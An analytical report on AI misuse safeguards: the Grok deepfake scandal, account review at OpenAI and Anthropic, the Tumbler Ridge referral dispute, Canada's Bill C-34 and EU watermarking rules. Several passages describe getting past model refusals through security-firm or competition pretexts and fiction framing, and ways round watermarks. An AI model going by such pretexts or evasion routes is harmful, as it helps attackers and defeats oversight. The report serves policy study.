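X publicly put the responsibility on users. Its Safety account said people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, and the company promised to suspend them and report harmful output to the police. Musk said critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. Punishing users may deter some of them, but it happens only after the picture has been made. Blaming users also doesn't explain why X's own account published the pictures.

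Some news coverage treated a post by the chatbot as a further reply. GB News' *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom over complaints* reports that Grok had "identified lapses in safeguards" and was "urgently fixing them". A language model generated that text, so it isn't evidence that anyone at xAI had found or fixed a fault.

### Investigations in the UK and the EU

Several countries banned Grok during the scandal, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The main European investigations had produced no decision by early December 2026.

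Ofcom opened its case on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and to protect users from it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that the regulator narrowed the case in October, after X fixed a problem that let some accounts see pornography without an age check. That problem was not directly related to Grok. Ofcom set aside X's duties on children's access for now to concentrate on illegal content, including intimate images and CSAM, and has made no findings on it. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to block the site. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is also investigating, according to the law firm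 CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

The European Commission began its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. It had announced no outcome by December 3, when Vergnolle published her analysis. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

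A ban added to the EU's AI Act took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers systems built to make non-consensual intimate images or CSAM, and systems that companies sell without reasonable safety measures against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed new rules when it hadn't enforced the old ones. The slow investigations support her complaint, but the ban covers standalone "nudification" apps, which the DSA doesn't reach. The DSA applies to Grok because Grok is part of a large platform. The ban's clause on safety measures could also apply to a general image tool like Grok, even if its developer says it never meant the tool for nudification. The ban will be hard to enforce too. A day after it took effect, NewsIreland.EU's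 *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU.

### Why marking the pictures would not have helped much

These pictures harmed the people they showed even though viewers could tell that AI had made them. The Grok account posted them, often in reply to a public request, and this marked them as AI-generated more visibly than any watermark would. If a woman's colleagues have seen a sexualised picture of her, telling them that it is synthetic doesn't restore her privacy.

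A watermark could still help if someone later reposts the picture as a genuine photo, because a positive detection result would help the woman show that it is fake. An investigator could also use the result to identify which company to ask for account records. Runway, which makes video and image generators, presents signed metadata in *Our Approach to Child Safety* as a way to trace content, but concedes that it isn't "a complete solution to misuse".

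### Consent that no classifier can see

A classifier may correctly detect that a picture shows an adult woman in a bikini, but it can't determine whether she agreed to it. She may have edited her own holiday photo, or a swimwear shop may have hired her as a model. A former partner could also upload the same photo with the same request. Better image recognition won't separate these cases, because the difference isn't in the picture. CCDH's researchers couldn't determine consent either.

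According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), EU law now requires that consent from the person shown in a sexual deepfake be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. A tick-box can't establish this, since the user may be lying. The safest rule for a general image service is to refuse sexualised edits of any uploaded photo of a person, whatever the user says about consent. This would prevent some people from editing photos of themselves, but that seems minor compared with the injury to someone who never agreed. To allow such edits, a service could require the person in the photo to prove their identity and consent, although that would mean collecting sensitive data.

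The ban covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Many of the Grok pictures showed people in bikinis, which may fall outside that definition even when the edit was plainly meant to humiliate. Companies that filter only what the ban covers could therefore still allow much of this abuse. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

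For sexualised pictures of children, consent is irrelevant, but the classifier has to estimate age and judge context. A 19-year-old may look 16, and a parent's photo of a toddler in the bath is usually innocent. Refusing such an image by mistake is a nuisance, but reporting it could send police to a family's home. At Runway, people review every flagged item before the company reports confirmed child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house for such reports. It made 516 reports in 2025.

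## Review after the fact: misuse reports and the Tumbler Ridge case

US law requires online services to report the child sexual abuse material they find. For most other misuse, AI companies write their own rules and often apply them after the user has the answer. A real-time classifier must block or allow an answer within seconds, but staff who review an account later can read months of conversations and compare them with those of other accounts. They then have to decide what to do about the person using the account.

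### What happens to a flagged account

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews possible misuse of ChatGPT. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, look for signs of a violation in what people write and how they behave. Trained reviewers consider the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

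A small number of cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against set criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI doesn't automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. ChatGPT instead directs people to crisis services, and parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert.

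A company can also give other companies indicators such as the IP addresses or payment details that a group of accounts had in common. Otherwise, a group banned from one service can continue on another.

### Misuse that appears only in the pattern

In September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), no single conversation broke the company's rules. A small shop might ask for a web page about garden furniture, but hundreds of accounts sending the same request in the same format are probably part of a spam operation.

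To find such a network, software has to group accounts by what they share and then assess each group as a whole. This creates a new kind of false positive. Students at one university who share an IP address and paste in the same homework question would look much like a coordinated network until someone read the conversations.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of misuse hidden in ordinary requests. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and traced it to what it believes with high confidence is a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers divided the work into small technical tasks and told Claude they worked for a security firm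 testing its clients' defences. Real security firms ask for the same kind of help, so a classifier scoring one request at a time had little evidence of misuse.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then, the group had broken into a small number of its targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, although Claude sometimes made up results, such as login details that didn't work.

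Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations check their own networks. Outsiders therefore couldn't confirm who was responsible or how much of the work Claude had done. Anthropic also corrected its initial claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second during the attack to thousands in total, often several per second.

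These objections cast more doubt on whether the attack was new in kind than on whether it happened. If Anthropic's report is broadly right, reviewing accounts uncovered a campaign that checks on individual requests had let through, but too late for some victims. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from this case, because Anthropic's reports can't include the campaigns it missed.

### Later misuse reports and what their counts mean

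In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused to help the user plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Although editing status reports is ordinary office work, the evidence OpenAI gathered led it to infer a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI would have learned much less by reviewing only the refused request.

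In November 2025, Google's threat researchers described a pretext much like the espionage group's. Gemini refused to help one attacker, who then presented the questions as part of a security competition and got answers.

The companies count enforcement actions differently. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since early 2024, whereas Anthropic counted individual accounts when it complained of distillation. One network can consist of a few accounts or thousands, so the two counts can't be compared. A rising number of bans is also hard to interpret, because it could mean more misuse, better detection or stricter rules.

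### The account that OpenAI banned eight months before the shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

| Date | Event |
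|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's software flags the account. Staff review it, and the company bans it without telling the police. |
| February 10, 2026 | Van Rootselaar kills eight people. |
| February 21 | OpenAI has confirmed the ban and that staff considered a police referral. |
| February 26 | OpenAI writes to the Canadian government that it would now refer the account. |
| April 29 | The first families sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. |
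| June 10 | The Canadian government introduces Bill C-34, which covers chatbots. |
| September 2 | People who were at the school file 30 more lawsuits. |
| September 21 | British Columbia announces its own lawsuit. |
| November 18 | OpenAI asks a federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. |
| December 3 | The judge orders the release of most of the chat logs on December 8. |

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gives the clearest account of the June decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and a human reviewer then considered whether it violated the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI found a violation but "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) also reports that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered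 a referral. The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

The monitor correctly flagged one worrying account among hundreds of millions, and the people who read the conversations agreed that something was wrong. But applying their rules led only to a ban, which protected nobody in Tumbler Ridge. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

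The "imminent" standard fit this case poorly. The attack came about eight months after the flag, so a reviewer who concluded in June 2025 that no attack was imminent may well have been correct. A better classifier or a more careful reviewer would not have changed the outcome under that standard.

### How the threshold changed

OpenAI's public rule had been similar. In August 2025, two months after the ban, it disclosed that it might refer a case to the police if it involved "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Al-Sibai reported in the magazine Futurism that people were furious to learn that OpenAI scanned their conversations and might call the police. Six months later, people criticized OpenAI for not having called the police in the Tumbler Ridge case.

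| Source of the rule | When to tell the police |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | An "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" |
| OpenAI on its June 2025 decision | "Credible and imminent planning" |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | An "imminent and credible risk", even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a time |
| Bill C-34, as introduced | Guidelines, still to be written, on cases with reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury |

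The main change is that a user no longer has to describe a plan. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company found it today. The April wording still contains "imminent", so staff must be interpreting the word more loosely than they did in June 2025.

O'Leary's assurance is easy to give in hindsight, and outsiders can't test it without seeing the new criteria. She wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", so the looser version may already have applied before the shooting. If it did, OpenAI evidently didn't recheck this account, which it had closed under the old version. A company that lowers its threshold should review its recent borderline cases, because the people in them may still be dangerous.

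In the letter, OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds at which its software flags violence. Altman later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police.

### What the lawsuits claim

According to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), the plaintiffs in the first lawsuits alleged that OpenAI's system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". They also claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

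The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about what happened next. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that the team under Chris Lehane, who is responsible for the company's public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. The plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning they don't yet have direct proof. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part.

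If the reviewers did recommend a referral, then people who had read the conversations recognised the danger, but somebody else could block the referral. The remedy might then be to let trained investigators make referrals without approval from above. If the reviewers didn't recommend one, the written threshold was probably the main obstacle, and the remedy might be to change the criteria, as OpenAI says it has.

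Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia argues "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That may be true, but nobody has established what the police would have done with the information. OpenAI, which initially asked for the cases to be moved to British Columbia, pointed out that the cases also involve local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools.

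The legal dispute is about whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Even for therapists, California law limits liability to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim, so the comparison may not help Stacey much if the conversations never identified one.

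OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. This is a better defense against complaints about what ChatGPT told the shooter than against the complaint that employees did not call the police.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal all of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs and withheld only a few parts, including advice about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Mother Jones had already reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI's safeguards failed during the conversations as well as after them.

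### The case for earlier referral and the case against

A chatbot company usually can't judge alone whether a threat is credible. It can read the conversation but doesn't know whether the user owns a gun, has threatened a classmate or has been visited by police before. Officers may have that information, and combined with it, a report that looks weak to OpenAI could show that the threat is credible. This is a strong argument for referring cases before the user has described a plan. A company that waits for a named target and a date is also more likely to miss attackers who don't mention them.

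Referring users to the police can harm people who were never going to hurt anyone. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Suppose, using invented rates, that the company referred one user in a million each year. The police would receive about 900 reports, and even if one in 100 of them concerned a real plan, about 890 people would come under suspicion over a novel, a bad joke or a violent thought that they would never have acted on. A visit from armed police can also endanger someone in a mental health crisis.

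Surveillance may also make the warning signs disappear. Someone with violent thoughts might tell a chatbot what they wouldn't tell a doctor, partly because the chatbot seems private. If users expect OpenAI to tell the police, some will stop sharing such thoughts, and the company will lose the chance to direct them to help. Others will switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, where nobody monitors them. How many people would do either is unknown.

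OpenAI was probably right to stop requiring a described plan before reporting a user to police, given how much harm could follow from missing an attack like this one. But a low threshold for human review is much easier to defend than a low threshold for police reports. A company can also take steps between a ban and a police report, such as interrupting the conversation to offer a human counsellor or alerting someone the user has chosen. After the shooting, OpenAI announced a feature for adults that alerts a chosen contact. Neither step would be enough if a reviewer believed that a user was preparing to kill people.

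Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to leaving these decisions to the companies. He told NPR that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them. A company deciding alone has reason to report too little, because reports can drive away customers, or too much, because a missed attack can bring lawsuits.

### What Canada's bill would require

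The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a chatbot company should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. As drafted, this standard doesn't require the danger to be imminent, so it could cover an attack eight months away. The commission would have to take privacy and freedom of expression into account.

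The bill would not create a duty to report. The guidelines would describe when a company "should" call the police, and the bill would not require companies to search conversations for harmful content. Companies would have to publish safety plans that include their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* describes this as a duty to disclose policies and statistics rather than to act. British Columbia's attorney general had wanted more, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

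Another clause would require the chatbot to stop the conversation immediately if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they could reach a person. This could help someone who is wavering, but it could also teach a determined attacker to avoid stating an intention.

Some critics think the bill goes too far. According to an opinion piece in the Epoch Times, it would turn chatbot companies into intermediaries between users and the police, and its unclear duties, backed by penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, would make the companies overcautious. The worry about overcaution seems fair for the duties on harmful content, but less so for police reports, which the bill would only recommend. The digital rights group OpenMedia asked Parliament to build protection for users' rights into the safety plans (Schuler, *OpenMedia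 to CHPC*). The government's review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable searches among the rights that the bill engages.

The reporting rules may prove to be the most useful part. Each company would have to tell the commission how many times it had notified the police, which forces it had notified and in what circumstances, though it couldn't publish the circumstances. For July to December 2025, OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 government requests for the content of conversations, with data disclosed in 62 cases, and ten emergency requests, with data disclosed in one. These figures don't show how often OpenAI approached the police itself. Even the Canadian counts would be hard to judge without knowing how many referrals uncovered a real plan, and the bill as introduced doesn't expressly require companies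 to report that.

The bill isn't law yet. A House of Commons committee was still holding hearings on it at the start of December, according to Geist's *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), and MediaPolicy.ca expects changes (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

### Stored conversations and the privacy of everyone else

Account review depends on stored conversations, but some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the AI company deletes each prompt and answer once it has delivered the answer. A hospital or a law firm has good reasons to want this. But it means that only real-time classifiers can check the traffic, and an investigator who later learns of a suspicious pattern can't search past conversations for it.

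The 30-day storage that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 is a compromise between these needs. It would be long enough for an investigation like the ten-day one into the espionage campaign, but too short for a case like Tumbler Ridge, because reviewers in February could not reread conversations deleted in July unless the company kept flagged ones for longer.

People outside the company can also obtain stored conversations. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), the company gives governments user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The Tumbler Ridge ruling shows that conversations can also become public through a civil lawsuit. OpenAI argued that the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, protected the logs, but Corley found that the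 company hadn't shown that the law applies to ChatGPT. The ruling leaves open whether the law can cover chatbots, but users' chats may not have the same legal protection as their email.

Anthropic designed Clio, the tool that found the spam network, to limit how much of users' conversations its staff read. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and the system discards groups too small to protect an individual's anonymity. Analysts can see that many accounts are producing the same kind of spam without reading the conversations, and they can ask for closer access only where a group looks suspicious. Anthropic excluded some trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements from this analysis.

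The method suits coordinated misuse, which produces large groups of similar conversations. It is much less suited to finding one teenager planning a shooting, because its privacy step removes conversations that resemble few others. To find that person, a company has to scan individual conversations and let an employee read the ones its software flags.

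## The European Union's marking rules

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires AI-generated content to be marked. This requirement is probably the main reason Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all introduced text watermarks between August and December 2026.

### Who marks and who labels

Article 50 requires a provider, a company that offers an AI system under its own name, to add hidden, machine-readable marks to the images, audio, video and text the system generates. A deployer, a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text to the audience. If an advertising agency uses ChatGPT to put a celebrity in an advertisement, OpenAI must mark the file and the agency must visibly label the picture.

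The law defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The law firm Paul Weiss points out that the definition doesn't require intent to deceive, so a digitally de-aged actor counts. Art, satire and fiction have a lighter disclosure rule, which lets a film disclose its deepfakes in the credits.

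For text, the labelling duty covers publications that inform the public on matters such as politics, health or finance. It doesn't cover novels, product descriptions or a chatbot's private replies. It also doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to Paul Weiss, the reviewer needs relevant competence and a spell-check isn't enough. A local newspaper can therefore publish an AI draft about the council budget without a label once its editor has properly checked it, but a website that posts such drafts automatically must label them. This exemption seems sensible because readers can hold a named editor to account, though it means many readers of AI-drafted news will never learn how it was written.

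Two large groups have no labelling duty at all. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media. The guidelines also explain that a platform which only distributes other people's content isn't a deployer, so Article 50 doesn't require it to read the hidden marks or even to keep them. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to do so. For much of what spreads online, the provider's hidden mark is therefore the only one that Article 50 requires, and the 2025 tests of social platforms showed how rarely viewers saw any label based on such marks. (Reading the marks is one way for very large platforms to meet their duties under the Digital Services Act.)

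### What needs no mark

Article 50 exempts from the marking requirement AI systems that only help with standard editing, those that don't substantially change the user's input, and those that the law authorises for investigating crime. The guidelines also list several kinds of output that fall outside the requirement altogether, including source code, single words and captions, messages between machines, and a model's intermediate reasoning.

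The editing exemption depends on how much the AI changes. Correcting grammar needs no mark, but summarising a text or rewriting it in another style does. Cropping a picture, removing dust spots or blurring the background doesn't trigger the marking duty. Removing a person from the picture triggers it if that changes what the picture means.

The guidelines also exempt AI translation from the duty to mark, but they don't forbid marking it. Claude marks its translations in full, so the Portuguese-speaking colleague's translated report still tests positive for Claude's watermark. Anthropic could try to switch the watermark off for translations, but a student could then easily get an unmarked English essay by having Claude write it in Portuguese and translate it.

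The guidelines also allow companies to leave source code unmarked, including its comments. Claude's watermark can appear in comments, so here too Anthropic marks more than the law requires.

### Deadlines, fines and enforcement

The duties began on August 2, 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, extended the marking deadline to December 2 for generative systems that were already on the market. Mistral switched on its watermark that day. Nobody has to mark content generated before August 2.

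The Commission published its final guidelines on July 20, only 13 days before the law applied, which left companies little time to work with them. The guidelines had no formal status at that point, because the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed their adoption until translations were ready. By early November, the official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), listed them as adopted and offered them in more than 20 languages. The adopted guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

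A company that breaks the marking rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), corrects earlier reports in China that gave the maximum as 7%. The 7% maximum applies to the new ban on "nudification" systems.

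National authorities enforce Article 50, and most enforcement news so far is about setting them up. Poland's office began work on October 28 and was the first in the EU to be fully established, according to 凤凰网科技. It can inspect companies, impose fines, take systems out of use and order companies to correct faults. The same report, published as the December deadline passed, mentions no fine for missing marks.

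### The layers each medium needs

Article 50 requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", but does not specify a technique. The details are in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the Commission published on June 10. Six independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs accepts every measure containing the word "will".

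The Code takes the position that no single technique currently meets all four legal requirements for most content, so it calls for two layers wherever a file can carry both.

| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required |
| Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document | Required | Required above 200 tokens |
| Plain text above 200 tokens | Not possible | Required |
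| Plain text under 200 tokens | Not possible | Not required |
| Output that can't leave a closed product, such as a car's navigation system | Enough on its own | Not required |

OpenAI's use of C2PA metadata with a SynthID watermark for images fits the first row. Companies may also keep logs or fingerprints of their output, but these aren't sufficient by themselves.

The boundary between text that can carry metadata and text that can't isn't entirely clear. The Code gives HTML files as an example of the first kind and text shown on a website as an example of the second, but a website normally sends its text as HTML. A company that offers both a chat window and a "download as PDF" button will probably have to treat the same answer in two ways.

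The Code's drafters think watermarks achieve "at least a basic level of reliability" at the limit of 200 tokens. Reliability can still be limited at this length, since OpenAI's detector missed about one in five unedited passages. The drafters expect the limit to fall as methods improve.

Applied literally, the limit would let someone obtain an unmarked 1,000-word essay by requesting it in seven parts, each too short to need a mark, and joining them. A provider can prevent this by marking text of any length, which is also simpler because the software doesn't know in advance how long an answer will be.

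### Who gets to use the detectors

Paul Weiss considers that the Code's requirement for a free detector goes beyond the express marking duty. The European Commission disagrees, arguing that Article 50 requires outputs to be both "marked" and "detectable", so a company that adds a watermark but gives nobody a way to detect it hasn't complied. The Commission's reading is more convincing, since a mark that only its maker can check doesn't help the people the law is meant to inform.

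Under the Code, companies must let anyone who may come across their AI-generated images, audio or video check them. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if their detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups must always get free, unlimited access. Google has signed the Code, so it needs to offer newsrooms access without the daily limit and the ban on bulk checks in its public detector.

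As an exception, companies may restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts with a legitimate need, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, because text watermarks are less reliable. The Code treats this restriction as temporary, until better methods become standard, but sets no end date.

This exception also fits awkwardly with the guidelines, which require that the means of detection be available to people who may be exposed to the content. Those people include a teacher or parent reading a suspicious text. Since the Commission has approved the Code, a signatory that keeps its text detector closed is probably safe unless a court decides otherwise.

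Under the Code, users must be able to download a signed record of a detector's result, with a hash of the content, the identity of the detector and the time of the check. A student wrongly accused on the basis of a result could use the record to show that the university tested an early draft and not the essay she handed in. But the Code doesn't require the record to include an error rate, so she still couldn't tell how often the detector is wrong.

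### Tests without a pass mark

Before launching a system, signatories must test whether its marks survive ordinary handling. For pictures, the Code's list includes compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing followed by scanning. For text, it includes replaced words, inserted characters, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Signatories must also test the marks against deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it onto other content.

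The Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate for marks. Signatories have to show "low error rates", measured for now with their own benchmarks, and keep the documentation ready for the authorities, but they don't have to publish it. Anthropic can therefore comply without telling the organisations that use its text detector how often the detector makes mistakes.

The lack of a pass mark is understandable in a first version, because a single threshold would be too strict for maths answers and too lenient for photographs. Keeping detection rates secret is harder to justify, because OpenAI and Mistral have published at least some of theirs.

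Signatories also have until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can agree on a standard way of sending a file to the right detector, build a joint detector that any signatory may join, add a "signpost" (a publicly readable mark that indicates which company's detector to use), or find another equally effective solution. According to the law firm Freshfields, the second draft required a publicly readable watermark for audio, images and video, but the final version made it one of several options. Google's detector, which recognises the marks of four companies, already resembles a joint detector, though under the Code it would have to be open to any signatory.

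### Whether current methods meet the standard

The Commission paid an independent expert to examine how AI-generated text can be marked and detected. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, Puccetti (2026) judged watermarks, metadata, logs and other methods by five criteria. Four come from the wording of Article 50(2), and the fifth, accessibility, comes from the rule that people must get the information in a clear form.

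| Criterion | What it measures | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | How well a method separates AI text from human text | Promising, but should improve |
| Robustness | How mature the method is and how well it survives editing | Promising, but should improve |
| Reliability | How consistently it works across subjects, and how hard the mark is to forge | Promising, but should improve |
| Accessibility | How easily people can run a check and understand the result | All methods can meet it |
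| Interoperability | Whether one check could cover every company's text | None can meet it unless companies and regulators agree on how |

Puccetti concluded that the methods come close to meeting each requirement individually but that no single method meets them all. The main obstacle is a trade-off between robustness and reliability. Forgers can exploit a watermark that survives editing, while signed metadata resists forgery but is easy to delete.

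Using both a watermark and signed metadata gives limited protection against forgery. Suppose Claude writes a harmless report and exports it as a signed Word file. A forger deletes the metadata and changes one sentence into a racist remark. The watermark in the rest of the report still points to Claude, and the missing metadata doesn't expose the forgery because genuine files often lose their metadata too.

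Because there is no common detector, Puccetti proposes a public service, run by a trusted authority or by independent organisations, that would check a text for signed metadata and then send it to each participating company's detector. This would be convenient, but the detectors' false positives would add up. With ten detectors, each would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% to keep the total near 1%, and would therefore miss more marked text.

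Puccetti's study, finished in January 2026, concludes that current techniques are "effective, robust and reliable" apart from a few weaknesses, which is more favorable than its findings support. OpenAI's later synonym test supports a more cautious conclusion, because the Code lists word replacement as ordinary handling, not as an attack.

The legal standard looks achievable for images. SynthID survived nearly all of the everyday edits in Google's tests, and C2PA supplies the signed record. Current methods for text would fail a strict reading of "robust", and they comply mainly because the law requires only what is technically feasible. The European Commission interprets "technically feasible" as the generally accepted good practice of the time. Companies don't have to adopt experimental methods, but they must keep up as practice improves. If Mistral's or anyone else's method survives editing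 much better, regulators could in time expect competitors to match it.

### Who has signed, and how many generators mark

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories can rely on its measures throughout the EU. According to the European Commission, companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate, and each national authority will judge those methods individually. Paul Weiss expects these companies to face closer scrutiny and more requests for information.

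About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By November 18, the European Commission listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labelling, including 56 that had signed both. Signatories of the marking section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney, the voice company ElevenLabs, or the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance.

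The list is a poor measure of how many AI generators mark their output. Companies that sell marking tools can sign the first section too, and its signatories include Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council, which are not known for their AI models. Signing is also only a promise, and a company that hasn't signed may still mark its output. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple and ElevenLabs among the companies that Google works with on AI transparency, and NVIDIA uses SynthID but is not on the list.

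A real measurement would require generating samples with many tools and checking each sample for marks. That is feasible for images, where the detectors have to be public. Outsiders mostly can't do it for text, so regulators may be the only ones able to find out whether a company's chatbot marks its answers. December 2026 would be a good time for them to start, since the grace period for older systems has just ended.

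### Open-weight models and providers abroad

Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them, and this matters most for open-weight models. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models' weights and also runs a chatbot. If it offers the chatbot in the EU, it has to mark the answers, but it has no such duty when it only publishes the weights.

The duty passes to whoever turns the model into a product. If a Dutch start-up builds a writing app on DeepSeek's weights and sells it under its own name, the start-up is the provider and has to mark the app's text. It may use someone else's watermark, but it must still show that the mark complies. The same applies to companies that build on a commercial API, probably including the European game developer who asked Google about Gemini's watermark.

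Someone who runs the bare model for private purposes probably has no duty under Article 50. The Commission encourages developers to build marks into their models, which would mark the output of people who give no thought to marking. But a person who wants unmarked text can remove the watermarking code or, as Puccetti notes, retrain an open-weight model to change its behaviour.

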